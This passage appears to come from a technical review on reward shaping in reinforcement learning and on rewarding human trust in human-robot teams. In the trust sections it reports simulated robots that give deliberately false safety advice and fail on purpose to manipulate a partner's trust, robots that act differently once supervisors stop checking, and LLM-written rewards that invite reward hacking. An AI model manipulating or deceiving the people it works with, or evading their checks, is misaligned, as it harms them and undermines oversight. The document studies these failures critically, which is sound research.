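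For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora therefore advises setting the starting values directly and leaving out the shaping term. A potential can also slow learning, because it acts like a choice of starting values. If those values are below the true ones, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting above the true values keeps that time polynomial.

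*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict". It fails in at least three cases:

- The agent chooses by the size of its estimates. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that the proofs rule this out. Suppose an agent picks actions in proportion to their estimates. With estimates of 1 and 2, it picks the second action two-thirds of the time. If a potential adds 10 to both, it picks the second only 52% of the time.
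- The potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of starting values has the same effect.
- A neural network stores the estimates. It has no separate entry for each state, so changing one estimate also changes others. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be worth using when states are continuous.

### Scale and offset

Shaping acts like a set of starting values, so its effect depends on the starting values the agent already has. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even the ideal potential can fail for this reason. They trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value function as the potential. When all the agent's estimates started at −1 or at 1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, the agent learned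 quickly but took longer to become reliable.

The explanation lies in the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

In the corridor with Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.1. A push against the wall scores −0.081, which is above the threshold, so its estimate rises and the robot keeps pushing until a random move takes it to the right. With Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.1. Even correct moves score only 0, so every estimate falls and the robot has to try everything, often several times.

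Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones, which adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the run. The designer sets b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the ordinary reward per step, where Q₀ is the initial value estimate. A step's estimate then rises exactly when the original potential gives that step a positive shaping reward.

A second grid-world experiment used distance to the goal as the potential, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal brought a reward, only the shift matching the starting value led to the best route within 250,000 steps. Two standard control tasks were then tested with a neural network, using ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, the agent solved the task reliably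 only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1. It did best with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole for a reward of 1 per step, shifts of zero or below outperformed the agent without shaping. Shifts above zero left the score close to zero, even though all the shaping terms in these experiments were potential-based.

The shift causes a problem at the end of a run, because the final potential must remain zero. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, the shift lowers all other potentials by 20, so the agent receives a shaping reward of about 20 whenever a run ends, even if it times out. In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, the agent found the goal quickly in some runs, but in others it got stuck going back to a square where an earlier run had timed out.

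If starting values are 0, the potential must be scaled to stay below the goal reward everywhere. Otherwise, the agent's first arrival at the goal will lower its value estimate. Müller and Kudenko's later system limits the potential for this reason.

If the potential is positive, a step that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ also earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, a step must raise the potential by more than about 0.005 for the shaping reward to be positive. A robot arm that moves a millimetre at a time may therefore be penalised for moving in the right direction.

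### Where a potential can come from

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* tested a potential based on distance to the goal, using a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Because a step towards the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress on average, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance divided by 0.8 as the potential. They also tested half that potential, and both versions made learning faster than no shaping. The halved potential was a poor estimate of the true values, so a rough guess was enough here, but the grid was simple and had no walls.

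To use distance to the goal as a potential, the designer has to know where the goal is and how to measure distance along routes the agent can take. Straight-line distance can lead a robot into dead ends. In Mountain Car, the car has to drive away from the goal to build up speed, so a distance potential would penalise a necessary move. Speed is a better potential but still imperfect, since the car has to slow down each time it changes direction.

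A second experiment from 1999 based the potential on subgoals. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. It rises from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four. To use this method, the designer must know the necessary steps and their order, and the agent's state must record which steps it has completed. If the order is wrong, the potential leads the agent to the wrong flag first. Even if it is right, the potential doesn't guide the agent from one flag to the next.

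Designers can make the potential higher in states that resemble those in a recording of someone doing the task, if they have a way to measure the resemblance. This potential gives the agent little guidance in states the demonstrator never visited, and at first it also draws the agent towards the demonstrator's detours. If the recording is a video of a person and the agent is a robot, designers must also work out how the person's body corresponds to the robot's.

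The ideal potential is the true value function, which designers can estimate from old records or during training. Old records can be misleading if the people who produced them knew something the records leave out. For example, if drivers took a mountain road only when they knew it was clear of ice, the road will look safer in the data than it is. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* addresses this problem.

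Estimates learned during training depend on where the agent has already been. *ARMS*, which learns a shaping reward by ranking the agents' own runs, reports that agents that explored too little began moving back and forth, and that the learned reward then reinforced this habit. More exploration reduced the problem. A changing potential can also stop matching the estimates the agent has already learned. Bahrpeyma lists as an open question how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

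A potential based on the judgements of a language or vision model needs only a description of the goal and a way to show the model the current state. The evidence on how well such potentials work is recent.

### Potentials from language and vision models

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 system uses a vision language model to judge which of two pictures is closer to the goal. They tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, using small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and checked 10,000 judgements per task against the true distances. Accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first picture. On four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second picture roughly 80% of the time or more, although the test showed every pair in both orders.

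The full comparison covered five tasks, with five training runs for each method, all scored on the task reward. The learned potential beat the unshaped agent on all five tasks. On the button-pressing task, where the labels were only 59% accurate, it also beat a reward that people had designed using information hidden from the agent. Adding the learned scores directly to the task reward, without the potential-based form, helped on two tasks and interfered with learning on the other three. On two further tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, the potential gave only a slight improvement.

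In a further experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Across 20 runs per setting, agents learned faster at an accuracy of 60% or more. Below 50%, they at first did worse than the unshaped agent but eventually overtook it, even when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong potential may have made the agent explore more. If so, learning faster than the unshaped agent doesn't prove that a potential contains useful knowledge about the task.

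*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score progress towards the current one. The score, multiplied by a constant, is the potential. The paper separates whether the agent learns the right policy from whether it learns faster, and leaves the question of speed for later work. On 20 grid-world tasks, the model's plans covered 55% of the subgoals that people had listed, and each plan contained about five extra subgoals. In a small trial, the software that checked whether a subgoal was complete failed to recognise the plans' wording.

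Their answer to the first question also has a gap, because the potentials don't cancel when the subgoal changes. The formula uses the old subgoal for both potentials in a step, but the next step subtracts the score for the new subgoal. Suppose the score is 1 when the robot picks up a key and 0 for the next subgoal, opening a door. The robot gains γ for the key, and the next step subtracts 0 instead of 1. Scoring the next state by the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

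### Rewards that language models write as code

A language model can also write the whole shaping term as a piece of program code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this without requiring the potential-based form, so the added rewards could change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function from a description of each task. In a second condition, it could revise the function up to three times after short trial runs. These are the average success rates over ten random seeds for four of the grid-world tasks:

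| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped a great deal where the agent had to find a key and open a door before it could reach the goal. On LavaGap and FourRooms, which need mostly navigation, every shaped agent did worse than the unshaped one.

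One of the most damaging errors was a small reward for something the agent could do at every step. In DoorKey, one function gave 0.02 for each forward move. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever gives a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. Such bonuses favour longer episodes because finishing the task ends the rewards. The opposite error, a bonus too small to guide the agent, was rarer.

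The gains from revision are less certain than they appear in the table, because the revision prompts also contained general advice about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave the same advice for the first attempt, revision brought no significant benefit for any of three language models on either of two tasks. With Claude Opus 5, for example, the first attempt already reached 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor. Revision raised both to 99.9%, but neither increase was significant. Good instructions at the start may therefore account for much of the improvement.

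### Testing whether a term speeds up learning

The first step in testing a shaped reward is to train an unshaped agent with the same learning algorithm, settings and number of steps as the shaped agents. Without this baseline, a designer working on LavaGap could have chosen the best of three shaped rewards without noticing that all three were harmful.

The training budget should include the experience used to find the shaping term. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that choosing a potential and tuning its scale both require extra experience. To measure the effect of this extra experience, Wang and colleagues gave the unshaped agents as many episodes as the agents with revised rewards had used, including trial runs. On DoorKey, the extra training raised success only from 2.3% to 4.7%. On Hopper, a one-legged running task, it helped more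 than revising the rewards had. The unshaped score rose from 453 to 882, while the agent with revised rewards had reached 525.

To test whether learning is faster, experimenters should score every agent on the task reward alone, in separate evaluation runs. They should decide beforehand how to measure success, such as by the number of training steps before the average task return reaches 90% of the best known value. They should also count the runs that never reach that level, since leaving them out would favour a shaping term that works only occasionally.

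Several random seeds are essential when rewards are rare, because an unshaped agent tends either to find the goal by luck and learn quickly, or to learn nothing. If 40% of unshaped runs succeed, there is an 8% chance that all five runs in a test will fail, which would exaggerate the benefit of shaping. With ten runs, the chance is 0.6%. If a language model writes the shaping term, several versions of the term are needed as well. On DoorKey, Wang and colleagues trained agents with five reward functions, using five seeds for each, and attributed about 96% of the variation in success to the choice of function.

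The next step is to train an agent with a deliberately bad potential. A simple way to make one is to reverse the good potential within its own range, which keeps the scale and offset roughly the same. In the corridor, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 become 1, 0.91 and 0.81, with the goal still at zero. If the original potential contains useful knowledge, it should clearly beat the reversed one. If both beat the unshaped agent by the same amount, the benefit probably comes from extra exploration or a lucky offset. The reversed potential also tests the code, because with enough training the agent should still reach the same task return. If it settles on a worse policy, the designer should check the final potentials and the discount factor. For agents that store their values in a table, Wiewiora's result gives a stricter check. With the same random numbers, a shaped agent should make the same moves as an unshaped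 one that uses the potential as its initial values.

Some signs of trouble appear before the comparison is complete:

| What the logs show | A likely cause |
|---|---|
| Shaped reward rises but task reward stays flat | The agent is collecting a repeatable bonus, or the potential leads to a dead end |
| Episodes grow longer without more successes | A bonus at every step makes finishing unattractive |
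| The agent seeks out failures or time-outs | The potentials are so negative that any ending pays |
| The agent repeats the first action it tried | Its starting values are too low for the size of the shaping reward |
| Correct small steps earn negative shaping rewards | The potential rises too slowly for the discount factor |

These signs should be investigated, and responding to them automatically can do harm. Wang and colleagues' software warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The running tasks had no definition of success, so the success rate was always zero and the warning appeared after every trial. In response, the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

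## Representing a person's trust so that a reward can refer to it

The shaping terms described so far depend on things a program can record directly, such as the square a robot occupies or the number of flags it has collected, but a person's trust is harder to record. Suppose a search robot visits two identical buildings, and its partner trusts it at the first but not at the second. If the state describes only the building, both visits count as the same state, so the reward can't be higher for one than for the other. To reward trust, the designer has to include an estimate of it in the state.

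The robot also needs to predict how its actions will change that estimate and how the change will affect what the person does. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) uses two models for this. A *trust dynamics model* predicts how trust changes after each interaction, and a *trust-behaviour model* predicts what a person does at a given level of trust.

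### Trust as a running count

A widely used dynamics model comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It keeps two totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones, and predicts

trust = α / (α + β)

on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Each success adds a fixed amount wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The starting totals represent the attitude a person brings to the first meeting. Strictly, the model describes trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its average. The curve becomes narrower as the totals grow.

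With α = 100, β = 50, wˢ = 10 and wᶠ = 20, trust starts at 100/150 = 0.667. A success raises it to 110/160 = 0.688, while a failure lowers it to 100/170 = 0.588. After that failure, the robot needs four successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.667.

This imbalance is called *negativity bias*. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured it in 75 people. Participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from a program that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 40 trials, on a scale from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on how the person had done on the trial, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

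In the model, the bias arises because failures carry more weight than successes and because high trust has further to fall than to rise. Low trust has further to rise than to fall, which can outweigh the extra weight on failures. With α = 50 and β = 100, for example, a success raises trust from 0.333 to 0.375 and a failure lowers it to 0.294, so the success has slightly more effect.

The model also makes trust stabilise. Suppose the robot in the first example goes on to succeed 80 times and fail 20 times. The totals are now 900 and 450, and trust is 0.667 again, but another failure lowers it only to 0.657. The state therefore has to include both totals, because a robot that stored only 0.667 couldn't predict whether the next failure would reduce trust by 0.08 or 0.01.

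If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

With these weights, trust settles at 0.667 for a robot that is right 80% of the time and at 0.818 for one that is right 90% of the time. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches the system's reliability. In this model, experience alone calibrates trust in an imperfect robot only if successes and failures have equal weight.

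Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had completed 100 trials with simulated drones that looked for threats. For each person, they estimated typical parameters from the other 38, then adjusted them using the person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, although they had limited those models to the drones' record of successes and failures. The model still needs occasional trust ratings, and its error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

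The Beta model omits some influences on trust. In the picture experiment, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer. The model treats both cases as the same failure. It also omits what people hear from others. *TIP* (2023) adds this for teams with several people and robots by counting a teammate's reported trust as indirect experience.

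### People who don't fit the model

In many tasks, it isn't obvious what counts as a success. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses. At each house, a drone advised them either to send in an armoured vehicle first, which took about ten seconds, or to go straight in, which was faster but harmed the soldier if there was a threat. The researchers counted the advice as a success if following it brought a higher immediate reward than doing the opposite. Trust ratings usually rose after successes and fell after failures, and the Beta model predicted them with a typical error of 0.127.

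The error varied a lot between people, and Bhat and colleagues sorted participants into three types. *Bayesian decision makers* changed their trust roughly as the model predicts. *Disbelievers* had low trust throughout. *Oscillators* had trust that swung widely and was hard to predict. Guo and Yang had found the same types in the drone data. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found them again among 130 people who worked with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Of these, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators.

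A reward for trust would affect these groups differently. For disbelievers, the average fitted weights were 0.43 for a success and 6.48 for a failure. With those weights, even a detector that was right 90% of the time would end up with trust of about 0.37, so it would receive little reward for performing well. For oscillators, the model's typical error was 0.243, about four times the error for Bayesian decision makers, so a robot rewarded based on its estimate of an oscillator's trust would often learn from an inaccurate reward.

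Knowing a person's type in advance would help, but it is difficult to predict. Chung and Yang trained a decision tree on seven traits, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, and it was right 70% of the time. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would have been equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants were of that type, although the tree did identify people in the two smaller groups.

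### What people do when trust is low

The 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues compares two trust-behaviour models. In both, a person is more likely to follow the robot's advice when trust is high. When the person doesn't follow it, they ignore the advice and use their own judgement in the *disuse model*, and do the opposite of what the robot recommends in the *reverse-psychology model*.

The difference matters most at low trust. Suppose trust is 0.3 and equals the chance that the person follows the advice. The robot advises on whether to wear protective gear, and without any advice the person would put it on with a probability of 0.2. The chance that the person wears the gear is then:

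| Robot's advice | Disuse model | Reverse-psychology model |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Don't wear the gear | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.70 |

If the robot has detected a threat, honest advice protects its partner better under the disuse model, but advising against the gear works better under the reverse-psychology model. If trust fell to 0.1, that bad advice would raise the chance that the partner uses the gear to 0.90. A robot that plans with the reverse-psychology model therefore has a reason to give bad advice and keep trust low, and it did so in simulation.

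The evidence favours disuse, meaning that people rely less on a system when they trust it less. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had people clear a table with a robot arm and let them step in to move an object themselves. People stepped in less often when their trust was higher, especially when the object was a wine glass. In Chung and Yang's experiment, disbelievers checked the pictures themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers.

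The only support Guo and colleagues cite for the reverse-psychology model is research on how people treat each other. The picture experiment provides some evidence against it. There were two possible answers, so a person who did the opposite of the advice would have had to switch answers whenever the program agreed with them. Only one participant ever switched when the shared answer was wrong, and only five when it was right. This isn't a strong test, because the program was right at least 70% of the time and few people had reason to distrust it deeply. Bhat and colleagues' drone planned its advice using the reverse-psychology model and a bonus for gaining trust. They didn't compare it with a drone that used another model, but they recommend trying others.

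### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking about it. A single slider is quick enough to use after every trial, while longer questionnaires cover more aspects of trust but interrupt the work. Yang and colleagues used a slider throughout the picture experiment and two questionnaires at the end. These are the average scores, all out of 100:

| Program's reliability | Slider after the last trial | Jian questionnaire | Muir questionnaire |
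|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three scores rise with reliability, but they differ on how much people trusted the program. At 80% reliability, trust looks nearly calibrated on the slider and far too low on the questionnaires. This is partly because the measures cover different things. The Jian questionnaire covers whether the system is deceptive or has integrity, while the Muir questionnaire mostly covers whether it is predictable and does its job. A designer who rewards "trust" is rewarding one of these scores, so the choice of questions partly defines the goal.

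*Reliance*, meaning how far people let the system act or follow its advice, can be recorded without interrupting them. But it depends on workload, self-confidence and what is at stake, as well as on trust. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who had little trust in the robot still let it pick up plastic bottles from the table, because nothing bad would happen if it dropped one.

Physiological signals are a third option. Guo and Yang describe earlier work that estimated trust from brain activity, the skin's electrical response and eye movements. These signals arrive continuously, but the sensors can be intrusive and the readings noisy. Researchers also need some other measure of trust to learn how the signals relate to it.

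*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, by Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), questions whether any of these methods measures trust. They argue that trust between people requires mutual commitment and the possibility of betrayal. In their view, people only rely on robots, because a robot can disappoint them but can't betray them. Lee and See's definition, which most of this research uses, doesn't require the possibility of betrayal. But the objection still points to a limit of the Beta model, which tracks only confidence in the robot's performance. A designer who cares about trust in the robot's honesty or good intentions needs a different measure.

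### Estimating trust from what people do

A robot can't ask about trust before every decision, so it may have to infer trust from behaviour. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) inferred trust this way in a simulated hospital. They recruited 19 people and analysed data from 16. In each of 60 trials, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it worked alone. After a failure, it gave an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

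Their model treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. When a delivery involved several rooms, they estimated that people sent the robot alone with a probability of 0.91 if trust was high and 0.46 if it was low. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% estimate that trust is high, and the person sends it alone. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises to

0.5 × 0.91 / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.46) ≈ 0.66

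If the person takes the controls instead, it falls to about 0.14. The robot then adjusts the estimate for the result of the delivery, using these probabilities:

| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
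| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

After a successful delivery, the estimate of 0.66 rises to about 0.73, because 21% of the remaining 0.34 moves to high trust.

The denials blamed the room information or said that nobody had been there to receive the delivery. They preserved high trust best, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using them when the robot is at fault. The differences between messages are uncertain, since 16 people can have seen only about 60 failures per message. Still, if a message can change trust when performance stays the same, a reward for trust may encourage the robot to find such messages.

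Mangalindan and colleagues checked whether the hidden state represents trust by comparing the estimates with participants' own ratings from 1 to 10, and the median estimate rose with the ratings. However, the scoring gave people a reason other than distrust to steer the robot themselves. A delivery by remote control earned 30 points, while sending the robot alone earned 50 for a success and lost 100 for a failure. At a 75% success rate, sending it alone averages only 12.5 points. It gives a better score than remote control only if the robot succeeds more than about 87% of the time, so someone who judged its reliability correctly could still take the controls.

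### The trust-POMDP and the cost of too much trust

Chen and colleagues had a robot estimate a person's trust and use that estimate in its planning. They modeled the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see part of the state and keeps a probability for each possibility. In their *trust-POMDP*, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The reward depends only on the task.

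The task was to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could let it continue or step in. These were the rewards:

| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues learned both trust models from the choices and questionnaire answers of 222 people online. In their behaviour model, trust affects how likely a person thinks the robot is to succeed, and the person weighs that against the stakes. Someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass expects a reward of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 from letting it continue, and the model predicts that they let it continue 14% of the time. If they think the chance is 90%, the expected reward is 1.8 and the model predicts that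 they let it continue 86% of the time. Including trust added parameters to the model but improved its fit to people's choices only slightly.

They then compared a robot using the trust-POMDP with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. In both experiments, the robot always succeeded if the person let it continue. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles, where people had little reason to step in, and left the glass until last. It earned significantly more task reward, both with 201 people who watched videos online and with 20 people who worked beside a real arm. People stepped in for the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person.

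Average trust developed similarly with both robots. The trust-POMDP did better by waiting to move the glass until people trusted it more. A simple rule to start with the safest object would probably have had a similar effect, so these experiments are stronger evidence that the order matters than that the robot needs a full model of trust.

Trust and task reward conflicted when Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that failed with the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot take the glass has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the team does better if the person steps in, which a person with high trust is less likely to do. The researchers also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and let the robot fail on purpose. The robot's best plan was to reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it dropped bottles to lower their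 trust before it reached for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to stop the robot from taking the glass.

A robot that planned to maximise trust rather than task reward reached for the glass first. Trust was still fairly low, so the person was likely to step in and would not see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the average task reward was −1.67 for this robot and −1.33 for the one that maximised task reward. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no real person worked with either robot. Still, the robot that maximised task reward deliberately lowered trust, while the one that maximised trust gave up task reward, a dilemma that later work on trust rewards tries to resolve.

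### State, reward or constraint

A designer who has an estimate of trust can leave it in the state, add it to the reward, or set a limit on it. Suppose a robot has three plans:

| Plan | Task return | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 0.7 |
| C | 6 | 0.8 |

If trust is only in the state, the robot chooses A. If the reward also includes 10 times the final trust, the totals for A, B and C are 15, 16 and 14, so it chooses B. If the multiplier is 40, it chooses C. If the robot must maximise task return while keeping final trust at 0.6 or above, it chooses B.

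Trust can be included in the state but not in the reward. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much trust is worth, because the robot builds trust only when that helps the task. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Trust-Aware Planning* with 79 people who supervised a robot for ten rounds. The robot could take an inefficient route that the supervisor expected or a more efficient one that looked wrong on the supervisor's map. The trust-aware robot took expected routes to build trust, then more efficient ones once the supervisor was less likely to check. This was significantly more efficient for the team than always taking the expected route. Trust in the last round averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took the most efficient route. The researchers excluded people who had checked the robot three times or fewer,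 so the results may leave out the most trusting supervisors.

This approach suits a designer who cares about trust only as a means to finish the task. Its weakness is that the robot will also lower trust when doing so helps the task. Whether it does so can depend on the behaviour model, as the reverse-psychology example shows, and this model may be the least certain part of the system. The reward also gives no value to trust that remains after the task ends, even if the same person has to work with the robot again the next day.

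Including a trust term in the reward makes sense when trust matters beyond the current task, or when the designer values the person's attitude for its own sake. The designer then has to decide how heavily to weight trust against the other terms, and the robot may seek trust it hasn't earned. Chen and colleagues' trust-maximising robot, for example, kept trust high by making people less likely to see its weakness.

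A constraint can require a minimum level of trust. This may be easier to justify than choosing a weight for trust in the reward, and it limits how much trust the robot can give up for the sake of the task. But the designer has to say when the minimum applies. In the worked example of the Beta model, one failure lowers trust from 0.667 to 0.588, so a robot that sometimes fails can't guarantee trust of 0.6 after every interaction. It could meet that minimum on average, since with a 90% success rate, expected trust after the next interaction is about 0.68. For a disbeliever who starts near 0.2, the robot may have no plan that reaches 0.6. A minimum also doesn't prevent excessive trust, so the robot with the unreliable grip would need a maximum too.

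The limit can apply to the task instead. The 2023 work by Guo and colleagues limits how much a trust reward can reduce task performance. Some policy always meets this limit, however little the person trusts the robot, because the best policy for the task alone loses no task return.

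## Adding a bonus for gained trust

In 2021, Guo and colleagues gave a simulated robot a bonus for advice that raised its simulated partner's trust, and they reduced the bonus as the mission went on. They wanted to stop the robot from giving false advice to a partner who distrusted it. This design was simpler than their later one, which limited the loss of task reward.

### The protective-gear task

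A person and a robot search 15 sites one after another. Both start with a rough estimate of the chance that each site contains a threat. The robot enters first, scans the site to get a better estimate, and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person then decides, goes in and finds out whether there is a threat.

Each visit costs health and time, and the total cost is the health loss plus 0.2 times the time:

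| | Health loss | Time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, gear on | 1 | 300 | 61 |
| Threat, no gear | 100 | 50 | 110 |
| No threat, gear on | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| No threat, no gear | 0 | 30 | 6 |

The task reward is the negative of this cost. If the danger is d, the expected cost is 50 + 11d with the gear and 6 + 104d without it, so the gear is worth wearing only when d is above about 0.47.

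Trust follows the Beta model, with a weight of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. Advice counts as a success if it is "wear the gear" and the person finds a threat, or "don't wear it" and the person finds none, whether or not the person followed it.

### Why false advice pays

Suppose the robot estimates the danger at 0.06 from its scan. The expected cost is then 50.66 with the gear and 12.24 without it, so the honest advice is "don't wear the gear".

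Now suppose trust is 1/3 and the person follows the reverse-psychology model, so they take the advice a third of the time and do the opposite otherwise. The expected costs are:

honest advice: 1/3 × 12.24 + 2/3 × 50.66 ≈ 37.9

false advice: 1/3 × 50.66 + 2/3 × 12.24 ≈ 25.0

False advice saves about 12.8, so a robot that maximises only the task reward tells the person to wear gear they almost certainly don't need.

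The result depends on the behaviour model. Under the disuse model, a person who ignores the advice uses the rough estimate from before the mission. If that estimate is also 0.06, they go without the gear 96% of the time after honest advice and 63% of the time after false advice. Honest advice now leads to the smaller loss, again by 12.8.

Under reverse psychology, false advice also makes later sites easier for the robot. A person with trust of 0.1 is as useful to the robot as one with trust of 0.9, because it can predict what either will do. The worst case is trust of 0.5, where advice has no effect on the person's choice. Guo and colleagues found that a robot without the bonus pushes trust away from 0.5 in whichever direction is quicker. Failures change trust more than successes do, so the robot gives false advice even when trust is slightly above 0.5.

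### The bonus

The bonus at site k is

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^{0.5k})

and the robot receives it whenever its advice is a success. At the first site it is worth about 30.2. In the example, honest advice has a 94% chance of being right and false advice has a 6% chance:

| | Honest advice | False advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected task cost | 37.9 | 25.0 |
| Expected bonus | 28.4 | 1.8 |
| Cost minus bonus | 9.5 | 23.2 |

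The bonus favours honest advice by about 26.6, which is more than the 12.8 saved by false advice, so the robot tells the truth.

This comparison covers only one step, while the simulated robot plans over all the remaining sites with a discount factor of 0.9. Looking ahead makes honesty less attractive to a robot that starts with little trust. From totals of α = 50 and β = 100, it needs five successes in a row to bring trust up to 0.5, and until then every success makes the person less predictable. Even an honest robot has only about a 24% chance of five straight successes, because the danger at each site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the best possible advice is right only 75% of the time on average.

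### What happened in the simulations

Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of robot, person and starting trust. They reported the total undiscounted task reward, which is always negative here, so a total closer to zero is better.

With an accurate robot, a reverse-psychology partner and a starting trust of 0.67, the bonus changed the average total from −798 to −801 and final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. The standard error of each average total was up to 1.5, so a difference of 3 could be due to chance. When trust started at 0.33, the bonus lowered the average total by much more, from −768 to −833, and raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

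Trust of 0.35 is still low. An equally accurate robot that assumed the disuse model, and so had no reason to give false advice, ended with trust of 0.48. Under the Beta model, these trust levels imply about 4 correct pieces of advice out of 15 without the bonus, 8 with it and 11 for the honest robot. The bonus therefore removed only about half of the false advice. The 2023 paper by Guo and colleagues says the decaying term encourages the robot to seek high trust early and keep it throughout. This description fits missions that began with high trust much better than those that began with low trust.

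In this simulation, false advice helps the team when the person starts out distrustful. Guo and colleagues argue that manipulation could harm the relationship over time and lead the person to stop using the robot, but the simulated person has to stay for all 15 sites. A designer who worries only that people will leave could add that possibility to the model of the person. The task reward would then give the robot a reason to avoid false advice, without the designer having to guess the size of a bonus. A designer who objects to deception in itself would still need a separate reward term or rule.

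### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

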